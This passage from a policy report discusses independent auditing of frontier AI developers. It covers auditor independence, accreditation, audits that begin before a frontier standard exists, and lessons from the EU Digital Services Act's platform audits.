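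It is difficult for auditors to stay independent in such a small market. The bill forbids the developer and the compliance auditor to hold financial interests in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But a specialist firm that earned its income equally from four frontier developers would lose a quarter of it if one of them left. A regulator could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. None of the arrangements described here seems to do this.

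Finally, someone has to check the auditors. In established fields, an accreditation body examines whether a firm is competent to audit against a particular standard. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, but a firm could meet them without ever having tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would use federal licences instead, and SAFA plans to set its own qualifications. Until there is a standard for frontier AI, any of these bodies can check an auditor's experience and independence, but not whether the auditor applies the right criteria correctly.

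### When audits begin before the standard

The accord's auditors will start work without a frontier standard to use, and those in Illinois may too. They can still carry out a list of agreed checks, such as trying to reach blocked addresses from a test environment, and report the results without an overall opinion. They can also compare a company's conduct with its own framework. An opinion that a model is safe enough would be much harder to defend.

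The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring the largest ones to commission a yearly independent audit. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Many of the Act's duties are broad, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. Under the Commission's audit rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. These benchmarks give the auditor a starting point, but they also give the platform considerable influence over what counts as passing.

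The same could happen with frontier AI. If six developers agree on criteria with their auditors in early 2027, a committee may later find it hard to ask for more, because the companies will already have built their controls and records around those criteria.

Waiting for the standard would probably be worse. SC 42 is unlikely to publish one before 2029, and the chemical industry went 14 years without compulsory audits while its members claimed to be improving. Early audits would also show drafters which clauses two auditors interpret the same way and which records companies keep. INCITS could use that evidence in its text, but only if the companies publish the criteria along with the findings. The dates agreed on December 3 include no deadline for publishing the criteria or the findings.
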